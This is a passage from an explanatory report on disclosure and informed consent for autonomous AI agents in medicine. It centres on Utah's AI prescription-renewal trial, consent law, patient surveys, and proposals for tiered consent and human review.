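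In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello judged most of Doctronic's drugs to be low risk, but had warned that approving one AI system quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Nine months after announcing a trial limited to existing prescriptions, Utah had approved an agent that writes new ones. In the state's defence, it approved Nolla's agent separately and with its own review stages, rather than letting Doctronic widen its service unnoticed. But it did so before any independent results from the first trial were public, and the state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

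Doctronic's trial was still in phase one after about seven months, and no public record appears to show a move to phase two since then. Its 12-month agreement was due to end around October 24, 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months if it applied at least 30 days before the agreement ended, and the Office had to decide before then. As of December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced a decision. If it granted the full extension, the trial can run until October 2027. If it did not, Doctronic lost its protection from enforcement in late October and owed the state a final report, including any incidents of harm, within 30 days.

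## Whether patients must be told, or asked, about an AI agent

Before Doctronic's agent renews a prescription, the patient is told that the service uses AI and consents to take part. A clinic that handed its own refill requests to a similar agent could skip both steps without its patients noticing. It is unsettled whether such a clinic would need patients' consent or could simply tell them that it uses AI (notification). The relevant law comes from disputes about human doctors, and the ethical duty is probably wider than the legal one.

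### What informed consent requires

Informed consent has five elements. The patient must have the capacity to make the decision, the clinician must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it, choose voluntarily and authorise the treatment. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* points out that capacity can change with illness, age and medicines.

A signed form does not guarantee that a choice was voluntary. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss a patient who wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and therefore refuses to let an AI scribe record the visit. The consent form promises that refusing will not affect care. But the medical assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor says, "I rely on this technology", and asks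 what the concern is. The patient gives in but then never mentions the drugs, and so loses the main benefit of the appointment.

Most legal disputes are about disclosure. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that US states are roughly evenly divided between two standards. Under the physician-based standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. The classic statement of the patient-based standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon had not warned a young man that a back operation could cause paralysis. The D.C. Circuit held that doctors must disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably consider important when deciding on treatment.

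British law adds to this test. In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a patient with diabetes of a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her son was born with serious disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must disclose reasonable alternatives, and that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would consider it significant. A patient who has told the practice that they distrust AI may therefore have a stronger claim to be told about it than one who has never raised the subject.

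Both tests are about risks, so they are of limited help to a patient whose only complaint is not having been told. In the United States, the patient must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that a prudent person who knew of it would have decided differently. Some states confine the duty to disclose to surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude a prescription renewal.

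### Treatment, data and who decides

A patient who agrees to keep taking lisinopril has consented to a treatment. That consent does not settle whether a company may keep a recording of the patient's interview or use it to train a model, or whether software may decide, in place of a clinician, that the renewal is safe. A clinic could have valid consent to the treatment, the data use or the software's decision without having it for the other two.

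Gerke and Simon think US doctors probably have no duty under informed consent law to tell patients about an AI scribe, because it only writes the note and plays no part in choosing the treatment. But wiretapping laws may require consent to the recording, and that consent has to cover what the clinic does with the recording. They cite a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and was criminally convicted.

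Consent to who or what makes the decision matters most for an agent that acts alone, but it has less legal backing than any other kind of consent.

### The argument that nothing needs to change

Some ethicists and lawyers believe that existing consent practice can absorb medical AI without any special disclosure. Their argument has five premises:

1. Consent law requires doctors to disclose a treatment's material risks and its reasonable alternatives, but not how they came to recommend it.
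2. Doctors already rely on many things they don't mention, such as journal articles, risk calculators and advice from colleagues.
3. An AI system is another input of this sort. It may be biased or hard to explain, but so are many drug trials and much human expertise.
4. The doctor still judges the input and makes the decision.
5. Regulators and hospitals are better placed than patients to check whether a tool works.

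If all five are true, a doctor need not mention an AI system unless it adds a material risk. Similarly, patients agree to a blood test without being told which machine will analyse the sample, and they can trust the result because the laboratory is accredited.

Cohen largely accepts this as a reading of US law. Most people would find it odd if a doctor recited every half-remembered lecture and the outcomes of the last thirty patients. He also tests the argument against systems that nobody can explain. A well-tested AI system is more like aspirin, which doctors can reasonably prescribe without knowing how it works, than like a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A patient would surely want to know if a doctor had chosen a drug by consulting the toy, because the doctor would have no reason to believe it.

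Cohen therefore expects doctors will generally not be liable for failing to disclose AI that helped them form a recommendation. He sees a stronger basis for a claim if the patient asks and the doctor lies, if the system is opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital adopted it to save money. He thinks the argument that the law should require disclosure is strongest when a hospital or insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to reject the AI's recommendation, and when the doctor has no good grounds for believing it.

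Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, reject the comparison between using AI and asking a colleague. They point out that a doctor chooses to consult a colleague, while hospitals almost always push AI advice to clinicians who did not request it, and that the advice typically prompts an action. This is a fair point about workflow, but it does not show that patients face a new risk. When AI advises an attentive doctor, the argument that nothing changes for the patient is mostly persuasive.

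### When no clinician decides

Even careful defenders of the no-change argument make an exception for decisions made without meaningful human input. When an agent renews lisinopril by itself, there is no doctor's judgement for it to inform. The argument's third and fourth premises are false in such cases, and it is irrelevant that doctors don't usually mention the journal articles they consult.

The premise about risks and alternatives still holds, but it may now support disclosure. Review by a clinician is arguably a reasonable alternative, and its risks may differ from the agent's, since a doctor with the full record could notice that a potassium test is overdue. However, if the agent proved as safe as a tired doctor working through a queue, a court might treat the two as ways of delivering the same treatment and find no material difference to disclose.

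Patients could also make a claim that depends less on risk, based on cases about substitute surgeons. Cohen describes Perna v. Pirozzi, in which a man asked for a particular urologist and two of the urologist's colleagues operated on him instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate. In Hurley v. Kirk, Oklahoma's highest court required doctors to obtain consent before a non-doctor performs significant parts of an operation. Cohen thinks these cases are the best analogy a patient's lawyer could use, and that the analogy is strongest where the AI replaces the doctor completely.

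The analogy has limits, since both cases involved surgery and the Oklahoma court stressed the added risk of injury. It also fits patients who sign up with an AI renewal service, and so were not promised a doctor, less well than patients whose own clinic gives its refills to an agent without telling them. The clinic's patients may well believe that their doctor still handles refills, especially if the doctor's name is on the prescription.

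A clinic should tell patients when an AI agent acts without a licensed person, because patients would naturally assume one was involved and only the clinic can correct them. This takes one sentence in a message, which is too small a burden to excuse silence. Some might object that patients don't consent separately when a covering doctor approves a refill or a nurse vaccinates under a standing order, but a licensed person is involved in those cases.

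The premise about regulators also holds only if someone has checked the agent. Patients in Utah's trial, for example, cannot rely on federal approval as they do with a drug. Asking for their consent does not make up for a missing check. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a doctor with good reason to think a tool is faulty cannot justify using it by asking the patient's permission. It makes sense for a clinic to offer patients a choice only after it has enough evidence that its agent is safe.

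A doctor's signature does not necessarily remove the duty either. A doctor who approves forty renewals with one click is not deciding each one. Cohen's analogy grows stronger the more automatically a doctor adopts the AI's output, and Stein and colleagues would require consent for systems that clinicians tend to defer to, because those systems are autonomous in practice.

### What patients want to be told

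The patient-based tests depend on what a reasonable patient would find significant, so evidence about real patients is legally relevant. Most people favour disclosure when asked in general terms. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites recent surveys in which 63 percent of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care, and 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on it.

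Stein and colleagues surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US health network, and interviewed 20 of them for about 20 minutes each. The participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, slightly shortened | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI has a role to play in healthcare | 4.29 |
| All patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care | 4.48 |
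| Patients should have the option to opt out of AI | 3.33 |
| AI should have sole responsibility for decisions on a patient's treatment plan | 1.38 |

The group was small and far from typical, with 20 white participants and 17 who held at least a bachelor's degree. The low score does not show that these people would refuse a renewal agent, because the statement was about sole responsibility for a treatment plan, which is much more than renewing a tablet for 90 days. The gap between the second and third statements suggests that people can want to be told about AI without insisting on a way to avoid it.

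Smaller qualitative studies found more disagreement. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient saw no benefit in knowing about AI use, since AI was the physician's tool, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, were similarly split. Some thought disclosure unnecessary if a professional was in charge and the AI was "merely a tool", but this condition is not met when an action is delegated to an AI agent.

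Telling patients that AI was involved can also change how they feel about good care. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence-Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about replies to patient messages, which 1,455 of 2,511 adults answered. According to HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025), respondents mildly preferred replies drafted by AI but were more satisfied when told that a human had written the reply. One of the researchers told Healio, in *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025), that disclosure "won't alienate patients".

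None of this fully answers the legal question of whether an AI system's involvement is material. A patient may want to know about the AI but accept the treatment anyway, so the information may not be material. Cohen suggests a better test, in which researchers describe the same recommendation to two groups, mention the AI to only one, and compare how many people accept. Cavalier's study comes closest, but it measured satisfaction with messages, not acceptance of a recommendation.

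Cohen cites a survey that YouGov conducted for a 2017 report by the consultancy PwC. It asked more than 11,000 people in several countries whether they would let a robot operate on them instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot did it better. In the UK, 36 percent were willing for minor surgery and 27 percent for major surgery. In Nigeria, the figures were 73 and 69 percent. Surgery by a robot is more frightening than a prescription refill by an AI agent, and attitudes have probably changed since 2017. Still, the answers suggest that many people care whether a doctor or a machine treats them, even when the machine is said to be better, and that a "reasonable patient" may differ from one country to another.

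The standard could also shift as agents spread. Cohen notes that patients' reactions depend partly on how common they believe AI to be, which depends partly on whether doctors have to disclose it. If clinics don't disclose their use of agents for ten years, patients may come to expect agents without having had a chance to object.

### Consent, notification or neither

Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who criticised Utah's trial, published a framework in JAMA in 2025 with her colleagues Danton Char and Sonnet Xu. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides by Mello, summarises the framework using two factors. The first is the risk of physical harm, which depends on how likely errors are to reach patients and how severe they could be. The second is whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour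 in a way that helps them. Under the framework, the organisation should seek consent if both the risk and the opportunity are high, and notify patients if only one is. If both are low, it need do neither.

The framework was designed for tools with human oversight, because autonomous AI was then rare in healthcare. Applying it to a renewal agent goes beyond what it was designed for. The table shows how six uses of AI would plausibly be classified using the two questions.

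| Use of AI | Risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe whose notes the doctor checks | Fairly low | Refuse the recording | Notification |
| Sepsis alert on top of nurses' own screening | Fairly low | Very little | Neither |
| Sepsis alert in place of nurses' screening | High | Very little | Notification |
| Agent that renews prescriptions alone | High for some drugs | Use a clinician instead | Consent |
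| Agent that drafts messages for a clinician to check | Fairly low | Question odd advice | Notification |
| Agent that sends treatment advice itself | High | Ask for a person | Consent |

AI scribes are a borderline case. The slides include a sample consent form for one, and recording laws may require consent regardless of the framework. Stein and colleagues propose a useful middle category, assent, in which the patient agrees to the tool without a full discussion of risks and alternatives. They assign scribes to this category and reserve informed consent for higher-risk systems, including autonomous ones.

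For the sepsis alert, the result depends on what the nurses do. In a teaching case in Mello's slides, nurses screened every patient at the start of a shift until the hospital introduced software that scanned the record every 15 minutes. The software missed sepsis in one patient, Mr Park, whose vital signs were unusual to begin with, and he died. A notice would have helped him little, since he could not opt out and was in no condition to monitor himself. Spector-Bagdady and London treat such alerts as part of the clinical environment, like sterile practice in an operating room, where the hospital owes patients good standards more than a choice.

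The case for asking patients before the renewal agent acts varies by drug. Wrongly renewing a vitamin would rarely hurt anyone, while wrongly renewing apixaban could cause a serious bleed. A service that renews both would do better to seek consent for every renewal than to explain to patients why it asked about one drug and not the other.

### Whether the framework relies too much on human review

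*Consent All the Way Down*, a critique on Stanford Law School's website, objects that the framework lowers a tool's risk rating when a human is likely to catch its errors, even though Mello, Char and Xu acknowledge that automation bias and lack of time may prevent this. The objection is strong, given that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation. A hospital could put an AI tool in the "neither" category because a human reviews its output, even if that review catches few of its mistakes.

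The critique also finds a tension in what the framework expects of patients. The framework raises concerns about overloading patients with information, yet suggests that a daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary might check it for errors. The critique questions whether she has the medical knowledge to do so. This objection is only partly convincing. Even if she cannot judge a drug dose, she may well know that her mother is allergic to penicillin or had a fall last week.

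The third objection is that the hospitals that must rate the tools may misjudge the risk. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8 percent of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. The "neither" category also requires no work, so a short-staffed hospital has a reason to underrate the risk.

These objections draw on a comparison with online privacy, where people click "agree" on policies they have no time to read. The critique favors having competent intermediaries judge AI tools on patients' behalf. It acknowledges that these do not yet exist in healthcare, and that there is almost no data on how well patients understand AI disclosures or how often they opt out when they can.

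In the framework's defence, some patients who are told that AI is involved will turn down care that would have been better for them. According to the critique, this is a valid concern for messages and mammography but does not justify silence about every tool in the "neither" category. A sensible fix would be to let a hospital count human review as a safeguard only after it has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

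The first objection mostly doesn't apply to delegated actions, because no reviewer can be expected to stop an error beforehand. The privacy comparison is also weaker for them. A hospital stay may involve dozens of algorithms that no patient could evaluate, but most people can understand that software, rather than their doctor, will decide whether to renew their blood pressure tablets.

### A right to refuse AI, or to have a human decide

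Patients may refuse a treatment for any reason or none, so it would be strange if they could not also refuse to have software renew their prescriptions. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes that patients should be able to know about AI's role in their care, choose and contest it, and reach a person when it matters most. Some patients also have a medical reason to want a person involved. Someone with unusual vital signs, like Mr Park, may be safer with a nurse who knows what is normal for them.

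*Race in the Machine* argues that medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal care, and that it is unjust to use it to manage the health of people of colour without telling them. Being able to refuse the AI would let these patients act on that information, but it may not give them fairer care, since the unequal treatment in the data came from human clinicians.

A right to refuse an agent requires little extra staff time if the patient then goes without the service, but a right to have a human do the job instead requires more staff. In the hypothetical health system with 10,000 actions a day, if patients refused the agent for 5 percent of actions, clinicians would have to handle 500 a day. At two minutes each, this would take about 17 hours, or two clinicians. At 30 percent, it would take 100 hours, or twelve to thirteen clinicians. The health system could therefore staff this right if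 few people used it, but nobody yet knows how many would.

Somebody has to bear the burden of providing a human decision. If the clinic charges for one, only patients who can afford the fee have the right. If it makes them wait longer, people who are about to run out of tablets will accept the agent even if they don't want it. If it does neither, other patients face higher prices or slower care. Gerke and Simon add that patients with limited insurance or no reliable transport may be unable to find another clinician, so telling them to go elsewhere gives them little choice.

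The objection based on quality of care is harder to answer. Cohen argues that if AI produced better outcomes across the board, patients would have no more claim to the old method than to an outdated diagnostic test. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, asked whether a surgeon should have to let patients choose the type of suture. Some automated treatments also have no human version. A patient who refuses an automated insulin pump is choosing a different treatment, with worse glucose control on average.

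Stein and colleagues would still let patients refuse in such cases, but only after a clinician has explained the added risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests a workable limit of respecting refusal where a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. Prescription renewals easily meet this condition, because clinicians still do them every day and no trial has shown that an agent does them better. Switching off a sepsis alert for one patient is much harder to defend if the alert works, because it removes a safeguard and gives the patient little in return.

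The right to a human decision also depends on clinics keeping people who can do the work. Once a clinic has dismissed the staff who handled refills, a patient who asks for one may get a hurried signature from a doctor who hasn't opened the record.

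## How to obtain informed consent to an agent that acts over time

Patients can give informed consent to an agent that acts over time, but one signature at the start is not enough. A patient who lets an agent renew their prescriptions agrees to acts that may continue for years, unlike a knee operation, which happens once, on a known date, and is performed by a surgeon the patient has usually met. By the third renewal, the company may have replaced the software, the clinic may have cut back its checks, and the patient may have forgotten the original conversation.

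### Why an agent is harder to consent to than a procedure

Suppose each prescription renewal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error. A patient who takes five drugs and renews each every 90 days will have about 40 renewals in two years. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9 percent. Some patients who would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would hesitate at about 1 in 25, so a clinic should describe the risk over the whole period that the consent covers.

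Errors would probably cluster in particular patients. An agent that doesn't know about a patient's potassium supplement will make the same mistake at every renewal, while most other patients face less risk than the average. Harm can also build up without any single bad decision, as the Utah Medical Licensing Board feared.

The software also changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic provides for regular updates to the agent's guidelines and safety settings. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* warns that when a system keeps learning, the explanation a patient received may no longer be true. An update may well make the agent safer, but the patient consented based on the old version's record.

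An agent may also pass work to other agents. Doctronic's patient guide, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), describes a platform of more than 100 specialised agents. Patients don't need a list of them, but may reasonably want to know if another company's agent will receive their data or make decisions about their treatment. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* recommends plain-language summaries of how the agents reached a decision, and a clinician who interprets the result in light of the patient's values. The summaries could help, but there may be no clinician in the conversation to interpret the result of a delegated action.

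Supervision may change without the patient noticing, because the screens and questions could look the same throughout. Utah's trial starts with a physician checking every renewal and ends with physicians checking a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. If they choose the sample at random, a patient with four renewals a year has a 66 to 81 percent chance that none of them is checked.

### Consent to each act, standing consent and tiered consent

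Asking for consent before every act gives patients the most control, and many like the idea. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed patients in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic about AI scribes. Of the 54 patients included in the analysis, 24 wanted to give consent every time a clinician used the tool and 12 at every visit. Only 6 wanted to consent once for all future visits, and the other 12 preferred that clinicians not use it at all.

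A scribe needs permission only once per appointment, but an agent may act far more often. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes would have to ask 288 times a day. People who get too many requests stop reading them, which is known as consent fatigue, and their agreement means as little as a doctor's hurried click on a draft order. If an agent must ask before each refill, a patient who misses a request may also run out of tablets. Asking for consent to each act therefore suits rare, high-stakes steps, such as stopping a blood thinner.

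Standing consent is one authorisation that covers a class of future acts by an agent. It can be limited, for example to lisinopril at the current dose for one year. Standing consent spares the patient repeated questions, but the facts behind it can change while it remains in force. Open-ended consent is worse. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, for example, the company tries to notify users of material changes, and anyone who keeps using the service accepts them. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* similarly criticises one-time consent to data use because people lose control over uses that nobody described when they signed.

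With tiered consent, the patient gives a limited standing consent, and the clinic asks again when the risk, scope or supervision changes. (In research on health data, the term usually means a menu of data-sharing options.) This makes better use of the patient's attention, but somebody has to decide which changes matter, and a clinic that saves money by using the agent has a reason to call changes minor. If the clinic asks again about too many changes, consent fatigue returns.

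The evidence for tiered consent is limited. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research*, a scoping review, found only one empirical test of a structured consent tool, a pilot survey of 12 dentists. The dentists rated the tool easy to use, but the survey did not show whether patients understood it. Tiered consent still seems the best choice for a renewal agent, because the other two methods have predictable failures that are hard to fix.

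### What happens when patients are told more

The most informative study of disclosure and consent is about AI scribes. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied 18 clinicians and 103 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. They watched clinicians ask for consent and interviewed them afterwards. The patients, who had all experienced an AI scribe at an appointment, completed an hour-long survey. Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6 percent) consented after a brief description of the tool, but 57 (55.3 percent) consented after a longer one that covered its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

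Nearly a third of the patients who had accepted the brief version therefore did not accept the longer one. The study was not randomised, and the patients were probably answering a hypothetical question, since they were completing a survey rather than facing a doctor about to start recording. The longer version added several facts at once, so the result doesn't show which of them put people off. The vendor's access to the data, which 61 patients did not want, is one likely reason. The participants were also unusually young and well educated, with an average age of 37.

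If a quarter of patients would change their answer on learning more, the brief explanation left out something they cared about, so this result is a poor reason for hospitals to keep explanations short. Some patients may have refused because they misunderstood the extra detail. The study did not test comprehension, so it cannot rule this out. Kathiramalai and colleagues did not test comprehension either, but only 6 of their respondents felt they understood AI scribes "very well".

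Lawrence and colleagues also cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, in which fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused a scribe when clinics used standard signs or a verbal explanation. The low rate may reflect patients' satisfaction, how little they were told, or the problem a physician in the NYU study described: "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

Acceptance of a renewal agent could be lower than these figures suggest, because the agent makes the treatment decision itself. In the NYU survey, 65 patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 44 with AI support for treatment plans and 31 with AI support for diagnosis.

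### A workable process

The clinic should first test the agent and set its limits, because staff can't explain a risk that nobody has measured. A nurse, pharmacist or doctor should then ask for consent, ideally when the patient first gets the prescription or comes in for a review. A patient with two tablets left has little time to think and will probably accept whatever is fastest.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit, confirming their consent at the visit, and keeping this consent separate from the general consent to treatment. A renewal often involves no visit, so the confirmation could instead be a short reminder at the start of each renewal, with a button for reaching a person.

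The explanation can be short and still cover what matters. A clinic might use this one for lisinopril, with invented figures:

> An AI agent renews some blood pressure tablets for this clinic. If you agree, it can renew your lisinopril for 90 days at a time over the next year. It cannot change your dose. No one checks a renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but a doctor checks one in ten afterwards, within two days. When doctors checked 1,000 renewals, they found 6 that should not have gone out. At that rate, about 1 patient in 40 would get a wrong renewal within a year. The agent sees blood tests from this clinic, but not from other hospitals, and it does not know which medicines you buy without a prescription unless you tell it. A clinician can do your renewals instead, free of charge, usually within two days. You can call this number at any time to speak to someone or to stop using the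 agent.

This takes about a minute to read aloud. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a similar format for AI that assists a clinician, with a one-sentence disclosure, a 30-second "AI Fact Label" and a link to further detail. Its opening sentence tells patients that a human remains responsible for their care. When an agent performs the action, that could mislead patients into thinking someone will check their renewal.

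The same proposal includes teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they have heard. For a renewal agent, the most revealing question is who will check the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. A patient who answers "my doctor" has not understood the main point, that the doctor will not check it first, and the nurse should explain it again. If the patient still cannot answer correctly after a second explanation, a clinician should keep doing the renewals.

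The clinic should record the wording it used, who explained it, the patient's teach-back answer, and the consent's limits and expiry date. It should also record refusals. It could note the reasons for them, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed for patients who decline to share their health records, provided that patients can get care without explaining why they refused.

The agent's software should check the record of the patient's consent before every act. Otherwise, a patient could withdraw consent on Monday and still receive an automatic prescription renewal on Tuesday. Once a clinician has taken over, withdrawal should also cancel any renewal the patient has not yet collected. Some laws already require consent that clients can revoke. One state's therapy law requires this consent in writing before AI helps with tasks such as transcribing sessions, according to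 a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

The clinic should decide in advance which changes require fresh consent:

| Change | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| Minor software fix | Log it |
| New underlying model that tests at least as well | Tell patients at the next renewal |
| Higher measured error rate | Pause the agent, and ask again before resuming |
| Doctors stop checking renewals beforehand | Ask again |
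| New class of drugs, or power to change doses | Ask again |
| Another company's agent receives patient data | Ask again |
| Pregnancy, kidney disease or another major change in health | Have a clinician review the case and the consent |
| Twelve months since the last consent | Ask again |

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should classify the changes, to reduce the temptation to call them all minor.

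If a patient doesn't reply to a new request for consent, the clinic should return that patient's renewals to a clinician rather than treat silence as agreement. This may add less work than managers fear. Suppose 20,000 patients each take one drug with 90-day renewals, and 30 percent of them don't reply. Clinicians would have about 67 extra renewals a day, which would take just over two hours at two minutes each.

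### Patients who need a different process

Doctronic accepts only adults and forbids users to give it personal information about anyone under 18, so a parent cannot use it to renew a child's asthma inhaler. A clinic that offers an agent for children would need a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The agent would also need tighter limits, because a dose that depends on weight can become wrong as the child grows. For teenagers, the clinic must decide who receives the agent's messages, because a reminder about birth control could reach a parent's phone.

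Some adults cannot give valid consent, or can do so only on some days. Utah's drug list includes donepezil and memantine, both for Alzheimer's disease, but neither the contract nor the Terms describes a check of the patient's capacity or a way for a relative to act on the patient's behalf. A patient with dementia who passes the identity check could therefore select "I agree" without anyone's help, while a spouse who manages the tablets has no proper way to use the service. When a patient cannot consent, a clinic should ask the patient's legally authorised representative for consent and send that person the agent's messages.

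In an emergency, clinicians may treat a patient who cannot consent if waiting would cause serious harm. That exception covers the treatment the patient urgently needs, and a hospital shouldn't use it to justify an agent's later, routine decisions. Someone who has run out of tablets can usually still consent. If there is no time to explain the agent properly, a clinician or pharmacist can provide a short supply in the meantime.

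Written notices don't work for everyone. One physician in the NYU study said three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the scribe did not support. Another decided against using it when a patient with a heavy accent asked whether it would understand him. Drug Topics (2026) reported a warning that Doctronic's service might not suit people who lack internet access or digital skills. A clinic can explain its agent aloud through an interpreter, but it should check that the agent can interview the patient safely in the patient's language.

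For patients with no other source of care, refusing the agent may mean going without the drug. Their consent can still be valid, just as a patient can consent to the only treatment for a disease. But their agreement is weak evidence that the service is good enough, because they would probably have accepted a worse one, so these patients depend most on someone else having checked the agent.

### The disclosure clause in the Doctronic agreement

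The Utah agreement has a disclosure clause, and its attached safety protocol adds consent to participate and human review on request. The table compares these provisions with the elements of informed consent.

| Element | What the agreement provides | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Proof of the patient's identity | A check of capacity, or a route for a representative |
| Disclosure | The company's name and contact details, AI status, data use, a complaint route | What the agent may do without a physician, the current review phase, error rates, risks, alternatives |
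| Understanding | The patient's acknowledgement of receipt | A check that the patient understood |
| Voluntariness | Human review at any point | Whether that review is free |
| Authorisation | Consent to participate | How long it lasts, how to withdraw, when to ask again |

The clause is better suited to telling patients that they are dealing with an AI system than to obtaining informed consent. It requires Doctronic to make "clear and conspicuous" disclosures, including precisely how it will use and share the patient's data. In practice, the opening prompt links to the Terms, which also cover trademarks, refunds and arbitration, and a patient could select "I agree" without opening them.

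The Terms state that renewals go out under a named physician "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", but the disclosure clause leaves this out. A patient who sees only the prompt and then a doctor's name on the prescription could easily believe that the doctor had checked it. The Terms also list the risks of Doctronic's video visits, such as incomplete medical records, and state that patients can see someone in person instead, but they have no such list of risks for AI renewals.

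The company's guide for patients is clearer about supervision, since it says that a physician need not approve each renewal. But it cites the urgent-care study, which did not test renewals, as evidence of safety. In the guide, the company also promises never to use patients' data to train AI models, while the safety protocol provides for using clinical outcomes in further training. The company may be able to reconcile the two, but patients can't tell from these documents.

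Doctronic's patients choose to visit an AI service, start each renewal themselves and verify their identity every time, so they are closer to consenting to each act than patients whose clinic sends refill requests to an agent in the background. The company could fix the most serious gap by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, saying whether and when a physician will review this renewal and how often physicians have disagreed with the agent.

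### Patient preference profiles

A patient could also tell an agent what they value before it acts. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) propose a "structured patient preference profile" made up of advance directives, a survey of values and an optional questionnaire about ethical views. The agent would consult the profile and adapt to the patient's feedback as circumstances change.

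They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical 67-year-old patient who has advanced pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, but the patient wants to continue aggressive treatment whatever the odds. In one version, the AI agent recommends palliative care against the patient's wishes. In the other, it gives a third line of treatment, whose side effects lead to the patient's death.

In this case, the agent already had the patient's preference, so a profile would not have settled how much weight to give it against the likely harm. Bisson and colleagues would address this partly through a separate safeguard, under which high-risk or irreversible decisions trigger human intervention and the system records who intervened.

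A profile also isn't consent, because a patient who rates convenience highly in January has not agreed to a new drug in June. Profiles seem more useful for modest choices, such as which language messages use or whether to discuss antidepressants only with a person. Lawrence and colleagues suggest a similar partial opt-in for scribes, where a patient might accept the tool at routine visits but not in mental health assessments. Bisson and colleagues propose their profile but report no trial of it.

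### A proposal for sub-Saharan Africa

Patients often have fewer alternatives in countries with few specialists. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines AI systems that diagnose or triage patients in sub-Saharan Africa without mandatory human review. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis where there may be no radiologist. In Zambia, AI systems screen for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease, and in Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones advise people whether to seek care.

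They propose three minimum requirements:

- Health workers or the system itself should tell patients, in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data, that it relies on patterns in earlier data, and that they can ask for human review.
- Every system should have a way for a patient or clinician to get that review before anyone acts on the result.
- Patients should receive an explanation of the result that they can understand.

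A health worker could give the notice aloud, and an app could use a simple visual sign. These are more realistic than a long form for patients who cannot read it. Brown and Yamoah call the first requirement "agent-aware informed consent", but it mostly describes notification, since it covers informing patients about the system but not how they agree to it or refuse.

The right to human review is harder to provide. Health services use the Tanzanian software because radiologists are scarce, so a patient who asks for a radiologist's review may wait weeks or find that no radiologist is available. A remote radiologist could review disputed X-rays and a random sample of the rest, but someone would have to pay for this. Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that researchers still need to study whether such review is feasible.

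They also collected no data from patients. Partly because validation studies and policy documents don't mention patient information or recourse, they infer that patients in the three countries lack both. The omission is a reason to investigate, but some health workers may explain the AI system without anyone recording it.

### Whether consent can make up for weak oversight

A clinic that cannot afford to check its agent's work might propose telling patients this and letting them decide whether to use it. This has some appeal, because adults may take risks with their own health, and someone without a doctor may reasonably prefer a poorly supervised agent to no treatment. Volunteers in drug trials also accept risks that nobody fully understands.

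Clinical trials still require ethics review and safety monitoring after volunteers consent. Consent also doesn't reduce the number of mistakes an agent makes.

The clinic can only learn the agent's error rate by having people check cases or follow patients' outcomes. Without that work, an honest clinic would have to tell patients that nobody knows how often the agent is wrong. Weak oversight therefore also weakens consent, because patients have to decide without knowing that risk.

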